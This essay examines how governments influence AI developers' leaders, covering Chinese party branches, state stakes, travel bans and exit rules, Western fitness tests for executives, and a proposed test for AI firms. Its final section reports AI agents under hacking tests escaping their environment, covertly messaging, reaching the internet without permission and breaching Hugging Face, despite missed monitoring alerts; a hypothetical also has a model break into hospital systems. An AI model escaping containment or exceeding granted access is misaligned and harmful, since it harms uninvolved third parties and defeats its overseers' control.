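In China, the Communist Party and the state influence the leaders of private companies without owning much of them. Party members form branches inside companies, state funds buy tiny stakes that carry a board seat, and officials decide whether some founders and researchers may travel abroad. Some people at Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese AI developers, reportedly need this permission to travel. A third, ByteDance, gave a state investor a board seat at a subsidiary in 2021.

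### Party organisations inside private companies

China's Company Law has required party organisations in companies since 1993, but they were fairly weak for many years, according to *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The law also covers foreign-invested companies. It requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for party activities but does not specify what role the party organisation should have, according to the US-China Business Council's *Communist Party Groups in Foreign Companies in China*.

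The Chinese Communist Party's own constitution requires any enterprise with three or more party members to form a party branch (Zeng, 2026, *From Party Policy to Law*). The party has about 100 million members in a country of 1.4 billion people, so a company with a few hundred staff will usually have at least three.

A party branch consists of the company's own employees, one of whom acts as its secretary, so its influence depends heavily on who they are. Managers can probably confine the branch to study sessions and social events if the secretary is a junior engineer. But if the secretary is the head of personnel, outsiders may be unable to tell whether management or the party decided a promotion.

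The party constitution gives branches much more power in state-owned companies than in private ones. In a state-owned company, the party organisation discusses and decides major questions, and Zeng finds in *Corporate Governance in China* that it dominates major decisions in practice. In a private company, the branch is supposed to see that managers obey the law, lead the trade union, protect the interests of everyone involved and help the business to develop. None of these duties gives it the power to appoint or dismiss a chief executive.

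Some branches have asked for more than this. From 2015, foreign companies in China reported that party representatives wanted a say in layoffs and promotions, according to CNAS's *Against Atrophy* (2019). Companies in joint ventures also reported demands to amend the venture's articles of association, its basic legal rules, to give the party organisation a formal place in governance. The second demand is more serious because directors have to follow the articles until shareholders change them, whereas a manager can listen to the branch's views on a promotion and then ignore them.

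Since 2018 the party has campaigned to make its leadership central to corporate governance. Zhang's *Integration of CCP Leadership with Corporate Governance* argues that this reverses 40 years of reform that had separated the party's political work from the running of companies. The European Chamber, which represents European businesses in China, worries that bodies outside the legal system will make business decisions less predictable. According to CSIS, a party branch also gives officials an opaque way to pass instructions to a company. An instruction passed to a chief executive by a colleague leaves even less of a public record than a telephone call from a minister.

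Interviews and documents from four private companies in Guangdong province show that the party has pushed hard for integration, but that the role and influence of party branches differ markedly between companies. The existence of a branch is therefore weak evidence that the party controls a company's leaders.

### The state's 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary

A special management share gives the Chinese state rights over a company out of proportion to its stake, much like the golden share in US Steel. The idea goes back to guidance from Xi Jinping in 2013. A government fund would buy a small part of a large media company, which could then raise money from Chinese and foreign investors and compete abroad without the state losing all control. The corporate-data company Sayari (2026) thinks Xi probably wanted more to bind the party and these industries together than to limit private companies' power.

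ByteDance owns the video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. On 30 April 2021 a state-owned company, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, registered a 1% stake in a subsidiary called Beijing ByteDance Technology, Yang and Goh (2021) reported. The investor had three state owners, which BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021) lists:

- a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator
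- China Media Group, the party-controlled national broadcaster
- the investment arm of Beijing's city government

The investor paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That is exactly 1% of the subsidiary's registered capital of 200 million yuan. The price was probably based on registered capital rather than the market value of a share in Douyin's business.

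The deal also let the investor appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The investor chose Wu Shugang, whom the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat* describes as a government official. The other two directors can outvote him, and he does not sit on the parent company's board, which chooses ByteDance's chief executive.

According to Euronews (2021), ByteDance said that the subsidiary related only to some of its video and information platforms in China and held some of their licences. Yang and Goh name Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The stake does not extend to TikTok, because ByteDance negotiated for the state to invest in the Beijing subsidiary rather than the holding company that includes its overseas businesses. These reports date from before ByteDance became a leading AI developer, so they cannot show whether the state's director has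 any say over its AI models.

A state investor bought into a subsidiary of Weibo, a Chinese social media company, in April 2020 and could appoint one of three directors, according to a Weibo filing with the US securities regulator cited by NDTV. The Asia Business Daily's *"Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the investor can also veto certain matters. The 2021 reports on the ByteDance deal mention no such veto.

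A director with one vote in three may still be hard to overrule. The internet regulator controls one of the investor's owners and supervises the platforms whose licences the subsidiary holds. If Wu objected to a news feature, his colleagues would have to consider what the regulator might do if they went ahead. The US government has similar leverage over Intel through export licences.

Regulators said at the time that they were worried about technology companies' market power and handling of user data. Oster and Osawa, reporting for The Information, saw the ByteDance stake as part of a wider effort to supervise social media and news, and expected the state to seek similar stakes in Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou. A seat at the company that holds the news licences would help the state supervise news, but it would do little to reduce market power, which competition law addresses more directly.

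### Travel approval for AI founders and researchers

Chinese officials have restricted the travel of AI executives in stages. In early 2025 they advised top founders and researchers to avoid the United States but did not forbid travel there. The reported reasons were data leaks, technology theft and staff poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans.

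By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives, including people at Alibaba and DeepSeek, were on a list of those who needed approval before any trip abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. State-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but such government limits are unusual at private companies. Officials add people to the list based on how important they think each person is to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

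In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). It is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone on the list.

The evidence for the list is good but indirect. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people who knew about the restrictions, some of whom said that officials had already notified several families. The industry ministry did not respond to questions, and the government has published neither the list nor any criteria for it. The evidence about DeepSeek employees' passports is weaker. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) relays a report by The Information that some DeepSeek staff were asked to surrender their passports, but does not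 identify who asked. If the company collected them on its own initiative, the episode would be better evidence of its fear of losing staff than of a state order.

Requiring company leaders to get approval for travel gives officials a way to influence them without removing them from their posts. A founder who needs permission to meet foreign investors or take a family holiday has a reason to avoid annoying those officials, even if they never mention the company's decisions. The requirement could also influence who leads a company, because a board that wants to expand abroad might prefer a chief executive who can travel freely.

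### Manus and the cancelled sale to Meta

Manus makes AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks without constant human direction. Its founders started the company in China in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for $2 billion. The following month, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment.

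In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned two of the founders of Manus to Beijing. Officials questioned Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, about possible violations of investment rules and then told them that they could not leave the country. They had not charged either man. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people who knew about the meeting.

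The commission ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April. In August, Manus announced it would soon operate independently again. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, a Portuguese summary of reporting by the Financial Times, says Beijing then planned to lift the travel ban and Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. Under the buyback plan, most of the former investors and the management team would buy the company for about $2 billion, and Tencent would become the largest shareholder, with less than half of the shares.

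Officials therefore issued a formal order against the sale, and unnamed sources describe a separate ban on the founders' travel. Officials may have used the ban to make the founders cooperate in cancelling the sale. The timing supports this inference, because the ban began with questions about the sale and officials planned to end it once Manus had agreed to separate from Meta. But investigators in many countries restrict the travel of people they are questioning, which could also explain the timing.

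A government may be entitled to block the sale of sensitive technology. If so, Manus lost nothing it had a right to when its sale to Meta collapsed. Its founders could still have a right to travel while nobody had charged them with an offence. If officials made the founders' freedom to leave depend on a business decision, they coerced the founders, even if the order against Meta was lawful.

Xiao kept his job throughout, but the state changed who could remove him. Meta owned Manus and could have replaced its management. After the buyback, a group of shareholders led by a Chinese company would have that power.

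### The exit rules of September 2026

On 22 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation that gives officials an explicit legal ground for some exit bans. It took effect on 15 September, six months after officials stopped the Manus founders from leaving China, so it cannot have been the basis for that ban.

Under the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), as translated by Sinocism, the commerce ministry or another national department may forbid a Chinese citizen to leave the country if the person has violated rules on export control, technology transfer or similar matters in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Bans on other grounds in the same article last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit.

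The regulation includes some safeguards against arbitrary use of power. The authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. It can skip this step, however, if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Every ban of this kind concerns a danger to industrial or technological security, so officials could invoke the exception often, and a person who does not know the reasons for a ban will find it hard to contest them. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* adds that the government has not explained when a violation counts as dangerous.

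The approval list has even fewer safeguards. The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation adds no general requirement to seek approval before leaving China. The reported list must therefore rest on some other authority, and people can be on it without having broken any rule.

China's immigration authority says the regulation is meant to make lawful travel easier and to target illegal cross-border activity more precisely. It told the state-run Global Times that tourism, study and business trips would go on as before (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). The article compares the rules with laws in the United States, which can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security, and in Australia, which has a similar power.

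The comparison is fair for the published provision, because most governments try to stop people from taking controlled technology abroad. It does not justify the approval list, which applies to people because of what they know. The National Law Review explains that American export law mainly regulates transfers of technology and does not restrict people's movement.

The published provision's reach will depend on how officials apply it. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warns that officials can define security vaguely and easily change the definition. Beijing is also considering adding AI agents to its list of controlled exports, according to RTP. If it does, a founder who moves an AI agent company like Manus to Singapore without permission could face an exit ban under published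 law.

The restrictions may also drive away the people they are meant to keep, since ambitious researchers may leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to list. According to Prior, Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks limits on skilled workers will do more damage than limits on capital, because companies cannot easily replace an engineer who cannot travel or who refuses a foreign job for fear of a ban.

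### Measuring the effect on companies

Zhang expects party leadership to harm the development of China's markets, while the policy that Xi set out in 2013 was based on the assumption that companies could grow with the state as a small shareholder. Comparing the profits of companies with and without party branches cannot show who is right. If companies with a branch earned 8% on their assets and companies without one earned 6%, the branch might still have contributed nothing, because large, established companies are more likely both to have the three party members needed to form a branch and to make steady profits.

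Following the same companies over time is more informative. If returns rose by 1 percentage point after companies formed a Party branch, and by 0.4 points over the same years at similar companies without one, the estimated effect would be 0.6 points. This estimate would still be wrong if something else affected the first group's returns at the same time. The state bought into ByteDance's subsidiary during a broad regulatory crackdown on technology companies, so a later fall in investment there could be due to the crackdown rather than the new director.

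Compliance is harder still to interpret. A party branch would make a company more compliant by persuading managers to stop falsifying safety tests, which would clearly benefit the public, but also by persuading them to delete criticism of the government, which might not.

Results from China may also not apply to countries where parties compete for power. A party branch may make a Chinese company more profitable because it links managers to the only party that will govern, which also controls the courts and the largest banks. An American company with a similar link to one party could be worse off if that party lost the next election. Anthropic could also challenge the Pentagon in two courts and win in one of them, whereas a Chinese developer has no court that is independent of the party. The same small stake or board seat could therefore give a government much less control over an American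 developer than over a Chinese one.

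## Legal tests of fitness to lead

Chinese officials do not publish their criteria for deciding which AI researchers need permission to travel. Britain and the United States control who may run banks, listed companies and defence contractors mainly through fitness tests, which have written standards and some route of appeal. Legislators wrote these tests for other industries, but a few already apply to the leaders of some AI developers.

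### Approval before appointment in UK finance

Regulators must approve a British bank's permanent chief executive before that person takes charge. This rule is part of the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies the regime to most financial firms. At banks and insurers, it shares the work with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England.

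The firm first assesses the candidate, using criminal record checks and references from past employers, and sends the regulator an application that sets out the candidate's responsibilities. The regulator then considers the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness. It has three months to decide. If it plans to refuse, it must give written reasons and let the firm and the candidate respond. They can take a refusal to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the regulators, which can order the regulator to reconsider but cannot approve the candidate itself.

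After approving a senior manager, regulators can still fine them, withdraw the approval or ban them from the industry. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley approved a reply saying that the two had not been close, but emails later contradicted this. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him and ban him from senior posts in finance for misleading it, since the friendship itself broke no rule. The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025. The process took more than five years, and Staley had left Barclays in 2021, so the ban mainly protected other firms.

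The evidence that the regime improves conduct is mostly opinion. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that it had improved individual behaviour, but they were answering their own supervisor. The Treasury received 58 responses to its 2025 consultation on reform, many of them from firms that bear the regime's costs. Most respondents supported requiring fewer approvals, and several expected faster hiring and easier succession planning. A minority warned that without an outside check, a group's headquarters could push an unsuitable person into a post. Neither the evaluation nor the consultation compared similar firms with and without the regime, so they can't show how much misconduct it prevented.

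Long delays are now rare. FCA (2026) reports that in the latest quarter the FCA decided 94.7% of applications within two months, and the PRA decided 98%. These figures leave out people whom the process deterred from applying. They also reveal little about how strict the regulators are, because a firm that senses a regulator's doubts can withdraw its application, and the public never learns the reasons.

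Firms complain most about the Certification Regime, which requires them to check less senior staff themselves every year. Large firms told the Treasury that this meant thousands of assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. The government plans to take the Certification Regime out of statute and to let firms notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of applying for approval. The government has included these changes in its planned financial services legislation, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Regulators have already relaxed the rules for emergencies, so that a firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager can let someone else do the job for 12 weeks before it has to apply for approval.

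### Removal by US bank regulators

American bank regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. Section 1818(e) of Title 12 of the US Code lets three agencies remove a bank's directors, officers and employees and ban them from the industry. The agencies are the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve. FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022) explains that an agency must establish three things:

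- misconduct, which means breaking a law or a written agreement with the regulator, engaging in an unsafe practice, or breaching a fiduciary duty
- an effect, such as a loss to the bank, a risk to depositors or a gain to the person
- culpability, which means personal dishonesty or "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety

The text of the statute, which GovInfo publishes, sets out the procedure:

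1. The agency sends the person a notice that states the facts and sets a hearing 30 to 60 days later. If the bank or its depositors need protection sooner, the agency can suspend the person at once, and the person has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension.
2. At the hearing, the agency has to show that its charges are more likely true than not. Anyone who fails to appear counts as having consented.
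3. The agency itself makes the final decision and must include findings of fact. A contested order takes effect 30 days after the person receives it.
4. The person has 30 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

A ban covers every insured bank and credit union. It also stops the person from voting for a bank's directors, since a banned owner could otherwise choose the people who run the bank. Regulators can relax or lift a ban in writing.

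Bank regulators have rarely used their removal power against the leaders of large banks. The Federal Reserve did not remove any top executives over the 2008 crisis. *The Banker Removal Power* (Lin and Menand, 2022) reports that the Federal Reserve issued an average of 7.2 removal orders a year from 1989 to 2019, 91% of them against people who no longer worked at a bank. In the first five years of that period, more than three quarters of the orders at domestic banks targeted presidents, chief executives, chairs and directors. In the last five, 72% targeted junior or mid-level staff whom the banks had already dismissed.

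The other two agencies' records are less well studied, but many of their recent orders also concern junior staff or proven fraud. OCC (2025) announced an order against a branch's teller manager who had taken more than $41,000 from customers' accounts. Reg Report's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026) describes a banker who falsified loan records, pleaded guilty to fraud and, according to the OCC, caused the bank's insolvency. But the OCC has also acted against a former chief executive of a large bank. In 2020, more than three years after resigning from Wells Fargo, John Stumpf accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million fine over the bank's sales practices.

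Da Lin told a Senate committee that the culpability requirement is the main obstacle (Lin (2023), in *Written Testimony of Da Lin*). Senior bankers usually fail by supervising badly, and regulators can seldom prove they did so wilfully. In one quarter, traders at JPMorgan Chase breached the bank's risk limits and warnings more than 330 times. Senior executives received the reports, but the bank mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. Of the 190 Federal Reserve orders Lin studied at domestic banks, only three were based on poor supervision or reckless management.

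Lin also found that regulators hesitate to impose bans that in practice last for life. She recommends shorter bans, limits on the posts a person may hold, and a lower standard for proving fault once a bank has failed. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Legislation Advances to Hold Senior Executives Accountable When Banks Fail* describes a 2023 Senate bill that would have let regulators ban senior executives who failed in their governance duties. The bill did not become law in that Congress.

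The number of formal orders may understate the effect of the removal power. Lin accepts that the Federal Reserve may discipline senior bankers by threatening to remove them, which would leave no public order. In 1933, Congress hoped that the power would make bankers heed informal instructions. A legal fitness test can increase informal pressure as well as replace it, because an official who can open a removal case may get a resignation just by mentioning that possibility.

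### Court orders barring company directors

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a federal judge to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of any company that files reports with it. The SEC has to prove the fraud and that the person's conduct shows "unfitness". Judges consider how serious the fraud was, how much the person knew and gained, and whether the person is likely to repeat it. The bar can be temporary or permanent, and the person can appeal. The SEC obtained 124 bars in the year to September 2024. British courts can disqualify an unfit director for two to fifteen years. About a thousand directors a year are disqualified, mostly after a company has become insolvent.

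In September 2018, the SEC asked a court to bar Elon Musk from serving as an officer or director of any public company, after he tweeted that he had secured funding to take the carmaker Tesla private. Two days later he agreed to a settlement under which he paid $20 million and gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years but remained chief executive. A judge approved the settlement without deciding whether Musk was fit to lead a company. The SEC thus changed Tesla's leadership by negotiating over a sanction it might not have won at trial.

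### Clearance for the leaders of defence contractors

An American company that handles classified material needs a facility clearance, and it can get one only if certain leaders hold personal security clearances. The senior management official (normally the chief executive) and the chair of the board must always hold one. Other directors don't need one if the board formally excludes them from classified information.

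Each candidate for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about matters such as debts, foreign contacts and criminal convictions, and investigators check the answers. Adjudicators apply 13 published guidelines and resolve any remaining doubt against the candidate. A contractor's employee facing refusal receives a statement of reasons, can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and can appeal to a board inside the Defense Department. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally declined to review whether a clearance decision was right.

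A chief executive who loses a security clearance can keep the job if the company gives up its classified work or moves it to a subsidiary with separately cleared managers. The process can be slow; Anthropic waited 18 months.

The Defense Department also examines whether foreign owners could influence a contractor's management. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no board seat, a board resolution denying it access to classified material may be enough. If the investor could control the company, the department can require its approval for some directors, or require the investor to transfer its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances. These rules matter to AI developers because state funds from the Persian Gulf have invested in several.

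Published guidelines offer little protection when a president bypasses them. None of the 13 guidelines treats disagreeing with a president about an election as a security risk. But in April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had said that the 2020 election was secure. Trump also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company where Krebs was a senior executive. Krebs resigned a week later.

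These systems differ most in who has to prove the case and who can overturn the decision:

| Test | Burden of proof | First decision | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers | The firm must satisfy the regulator that the candidate is fit | The regulator | The Upper Tribunal |
| US bank removals | The agency must prove misconduct, effect and culpability | The agency | A federal court of appeals |
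| US director bars | The SEC must prove fraud and unfitness | Usually a federal judge | A federal court of appeals |
| US defence clearances | The candidate must overcome any doubt | The Defense Department | Almost none on the merits |

### What applies to AI developers now

No major jurisdiction appears to require regulators to approve an AI developer's leaders, or to have a fitness test written for AI that would let regulators remove them. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 regulate what developers do. California's law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and makes developers report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The penalty is a fine on the company of up to $1 million, which a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay, and the law does not remove the executive responsible.

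The older tests apply to AI developers in some circumstances. A court could bar the chief executive of a listed developer for defrauding investors, and a developer that does classified work needs leaders with security clearances. Neither test would necessarily disqualify a leader who hid a model's dangerous failure from the authorities.

Proposals for AI have mostly concerned companies rather than individuals. Under the federal charter that McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss, a regulator could shut down an unsafe developer's work. Officials might never use such a severe sanction, just as bank regulators have hesitated to impose lifetime bans. A threat to remove one executive would be more believable.

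### A hypothetical test for AI developers

Congress could base a test for AI developers on section 1818(e) and limit it to companies that train the most capable models. The test should cover only a few posts, because the complaints about Britain's Certification Regime suggest that checking large numbers of junior staff costs a lot and achieves little. Covering the chief executive, the chair of the board, the head of security and whoever approves the release of new models would be enough.

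The test would also need to cover founders' votes. If a regulator removed Mark Zuckerberg as Meta's chief executive but let him keep his votes, he could elect directors who followed his instructions. A ban on voting for directors, like the one for bankers, would prevent this. At Anthropic, such a ban on one founder would remove one of the seven votes that decide how the founders use their controlling share.

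Three kinds of misconduct could count:

- knowingly making a false statement to a regulator, or to an auditor whose report the law requires
- concealing an incident that the law requires the company to report
- failing to disclose a foreign tie that a published form asks about

The rule on foreign ties needs the most careful drafting. Many AI researchers come from abroad and have family there, so nationality and ancestry must not count by themselves. The form should ask about payments from foreign governments and close relationships with people who work for them or seek controlled technology. Specific questions make the duty to disclose clear, so a leader could not justify leaving out a relationship by saying that nobody had asked.

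The agency would also have to show that the misconduct put people at serious risk or stopped regulators from assessing a risk, and that the leader was dishonest or showed wilful or continuing disregard for safety. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's computers during a test on 1 March, and the law gives the developer 15 days to report it. The chief executive has the logs deleted and signs a statement on 31 March that no incident has occurred. She would fail the legal test because she concealed the incident and lied about it, the regulator could not warn the hospital, and the deletion is strong evidence of dishonesty.

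If she had instead waited until 25 March to report the break-in because her engineers were still checking what had happened, she would have been nine days late. The regulator could fine the company, but one late report made in good faith shows neither dishonesty nor disregard. A harder case is a chief executive who has never set up a system for reporting incidents and so knows nothing about the break-in. He would probably escape sanction under the bankers' standard, for the reasons Lin gives. Congress could cover him by creating a lighter sanction for negligence alone, such as a two-year ban on approving releases.

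Criticizing the government, suing it, refusing its contracts or supporting an opposition party should not count as misconduct or as evidence of bad character. The statute would have to say so explicitly, because officials can treat almost anything as a reason for distrust. The Pentagon, for example, treated Anthropic's public statements this way. Public predictions about AI should also be exempt, even exaggerated ones. Otherwise, officials who consider talk of catastrophe a hoax could prosecute a warning as a false statement. If a leader shows that criticism was probably a motive for the case, the agency should have to prove that it would have brought the case anyway, as courts already require in retaliation lawsuits.

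Congress would also have to choose between approving leaders in advance and removing them afterwards. Advance approval could keep out an unsuitable person before they did any harm, but it would give officials a say in boardroom disputes over who should lead. If the law had required approval for Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, officials could have settled the dispute by delaying their answer. A removal power would give officials less influence, because the leader would stay in the job until officials proved their case.

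### Who would apply the test

Even well-drafted criteria can be abused if the official applying them answers to a president who wants a particular person installed or removed. Congress used to address this by creating independent agencies. Their members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for specified reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection against dismissal for most of these agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

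In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same limit for the same agency. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them under about 80 statutes, which Roberts considered plainly executive work.

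Roberts argued that officials whom the president can dismiss are accountable to him, and through him to voters. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the president "emerges with far greater power than ever before", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. Roberts's argument is stronger for general policy than for fitness cases. Voters can reasonably decide how strictly the government should regulate AI, but whether an executive lied to a regulator is a question of fact that shouldn't depend on who won an election.

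According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the ruling lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will. The president could almost certainly dismiss the heads of a new AI commission too, since it would investigate companies and enforce the law against them. The Court suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different because it follows the tradition of the early national banks, but an AI regulator would have no such history.

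The same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while the litigation continues. Trump had tried to dismiss her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies, after spending months demanding lower interest rates from the Federal Reserve. The law gave her a right to answer the accusation, and Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that the administration lost because it had not let her do so. A president who dislikes an official's policies has a motive to accuse that official of misconduct, and he would have the same motive with a chief executive.

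### What courts and fixed criteria can still do

Congress could have a federal judge decide fitness cases, as in director bars. An agency under the president would investigate and bring the case, but the leader would keep the post until the agency had proved its charges to a judge whom the president cannot dismiss. This would protect leaders much better than section 1818(e) protects bankers, because under that section the agency that brings the charges also decides them. If a leader had to be suspended before the case was decided, a judge could review the suspension within days. A separate AI tribunal would be riskier, because the Court in *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary from dismissal.

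Precise statutory criteria would limit agencies' discretion because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). An agency could not interpret "foreign tie" to include a foreign-born spouse if Congress had defined the term more narrowly. Judges still defer heavily to officials' predictions about national security, as the D.C. Circuit's majority did in Anthropic's case. A fitness test should therefore cover only whether a leader failed to disclose a tie, which a judge can establish from evidence, and leave predictions about disloyalty to the clearance system.

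Courts could free an innocent chief executive, but they can do far less about a president who protects a guilty one he likes, because they generally refuse to order an agency to bring a case. After Huang's reinstatement, the Los Angeles Times asked whether favoured companies would now be immune in practice from regulators that are supposed to be neutral.

Bank regulators' enforcement activity can change quickly. American Banker's *Enforcement is down under Trump* reports that formal actions against banks, as distinct from individual employees, fell from 116 in 2024 to 52 in 2025. Experts disagree about whether regulators have become more lenient or have switched to other methods. Enforcement fell less sharply over a longer period. Researchers cited by Banking Dive counted an average of 341 enforcement actions a year by the three main agencies from 2017 to 2019 and 263 from 2023 to 2025, a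 fall of 23%. The number of banks fell by about 30% between 2015 and 2025, so mergers might explain the longer decline, but they cannot explain why actions fell by more than half in one year.

Congress could let state attorneys general bring fitness cases too, so that a president could not protect a leader by doing nothing. That would give more politicians the chance to harass an executive, and state officials can misuse their powers too, as Maria Vullo was accused of doing in New York. Requiring every official to prove the case to a judge would limit such abuse. A judge should also have to review the evidence and approve any settlement in which a leader resigns. Otherwise, officials could use the threat of a case to obtain resignations that they could not win in court.

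A fitness test also depends on people inside the company noticing misconduct and being able to report it. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes giving developers' safety teams the kind of protection that independent agencies had. When Caputo wrote, OpenAI's leaders chose the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which decided which of the safety staff's warnings to pass on to them and the board. Caputo would have the board approve the group's members, protect them from dismissal and give them funding that does not depend on the company's growth.

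*Slaughter* does not prevent this, because it limits Congress's power to restrict the president and does not apply to a company's internal rules. A developer could therefore give its safety staff more job security than Congress can now give a member of the FTC. Caputo accepts that these protections would slow decisions and take resources from other work. Founders who control the board could also repeal them if they became inconvenient, unless the law required the company to keep them.

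## The case for state influence over leaders

A government that can remove an AI developer's chief executive, even under a carefully drafted fitness test, takes over part of a choice that normally belongs to the company's owners. The case for letting it do so has five premises:

1. A few executives take decisions that put people outside their companies at serious risk.
2. Other people in the same posts would decide differently.
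3. Checks inside the companies do not reliably restrain or replace a leader who takes bad risks.
4. Rules about what companies may do are not enough to control the danger.
5. The state is the right body to act.

The argument needs all five. For example, the state would gain nothing by replacing leaders if their successors would make the same decisions, however dangerous those decisions were.

### Who decided what before the attack on Hugging Face

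In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not agreed to its risks.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does not name any executive as having made the decisions that led to the attack. Staff below executive level clearly made some of them. In late May a team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The staff leading the response rebuilt the affected service, and testing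 resumed.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it reckless for OpenAI to keep testing after it had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). On this evidence, "reckless" describes the company better than any one person in it, because the people who handled the July outage did not know what the message board was or why it mattered.

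Other decisions were matters of policy. OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, and without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. Top leaders are responsible for policies like these, even if someone junior drafted them, because leaders decide how much research the company will delay for safety. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. Sam Altman said it had also moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

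California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not properly secured. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants, but no executives.

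Altman rejects Bonta's description. He defends iterative deployment, his term for releasing models in stages and learning from their use, because some risks appear only when a system is used in the real world. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added that the most frightening course would be to switch on a finished system that nobody had tested in a more controlled form.

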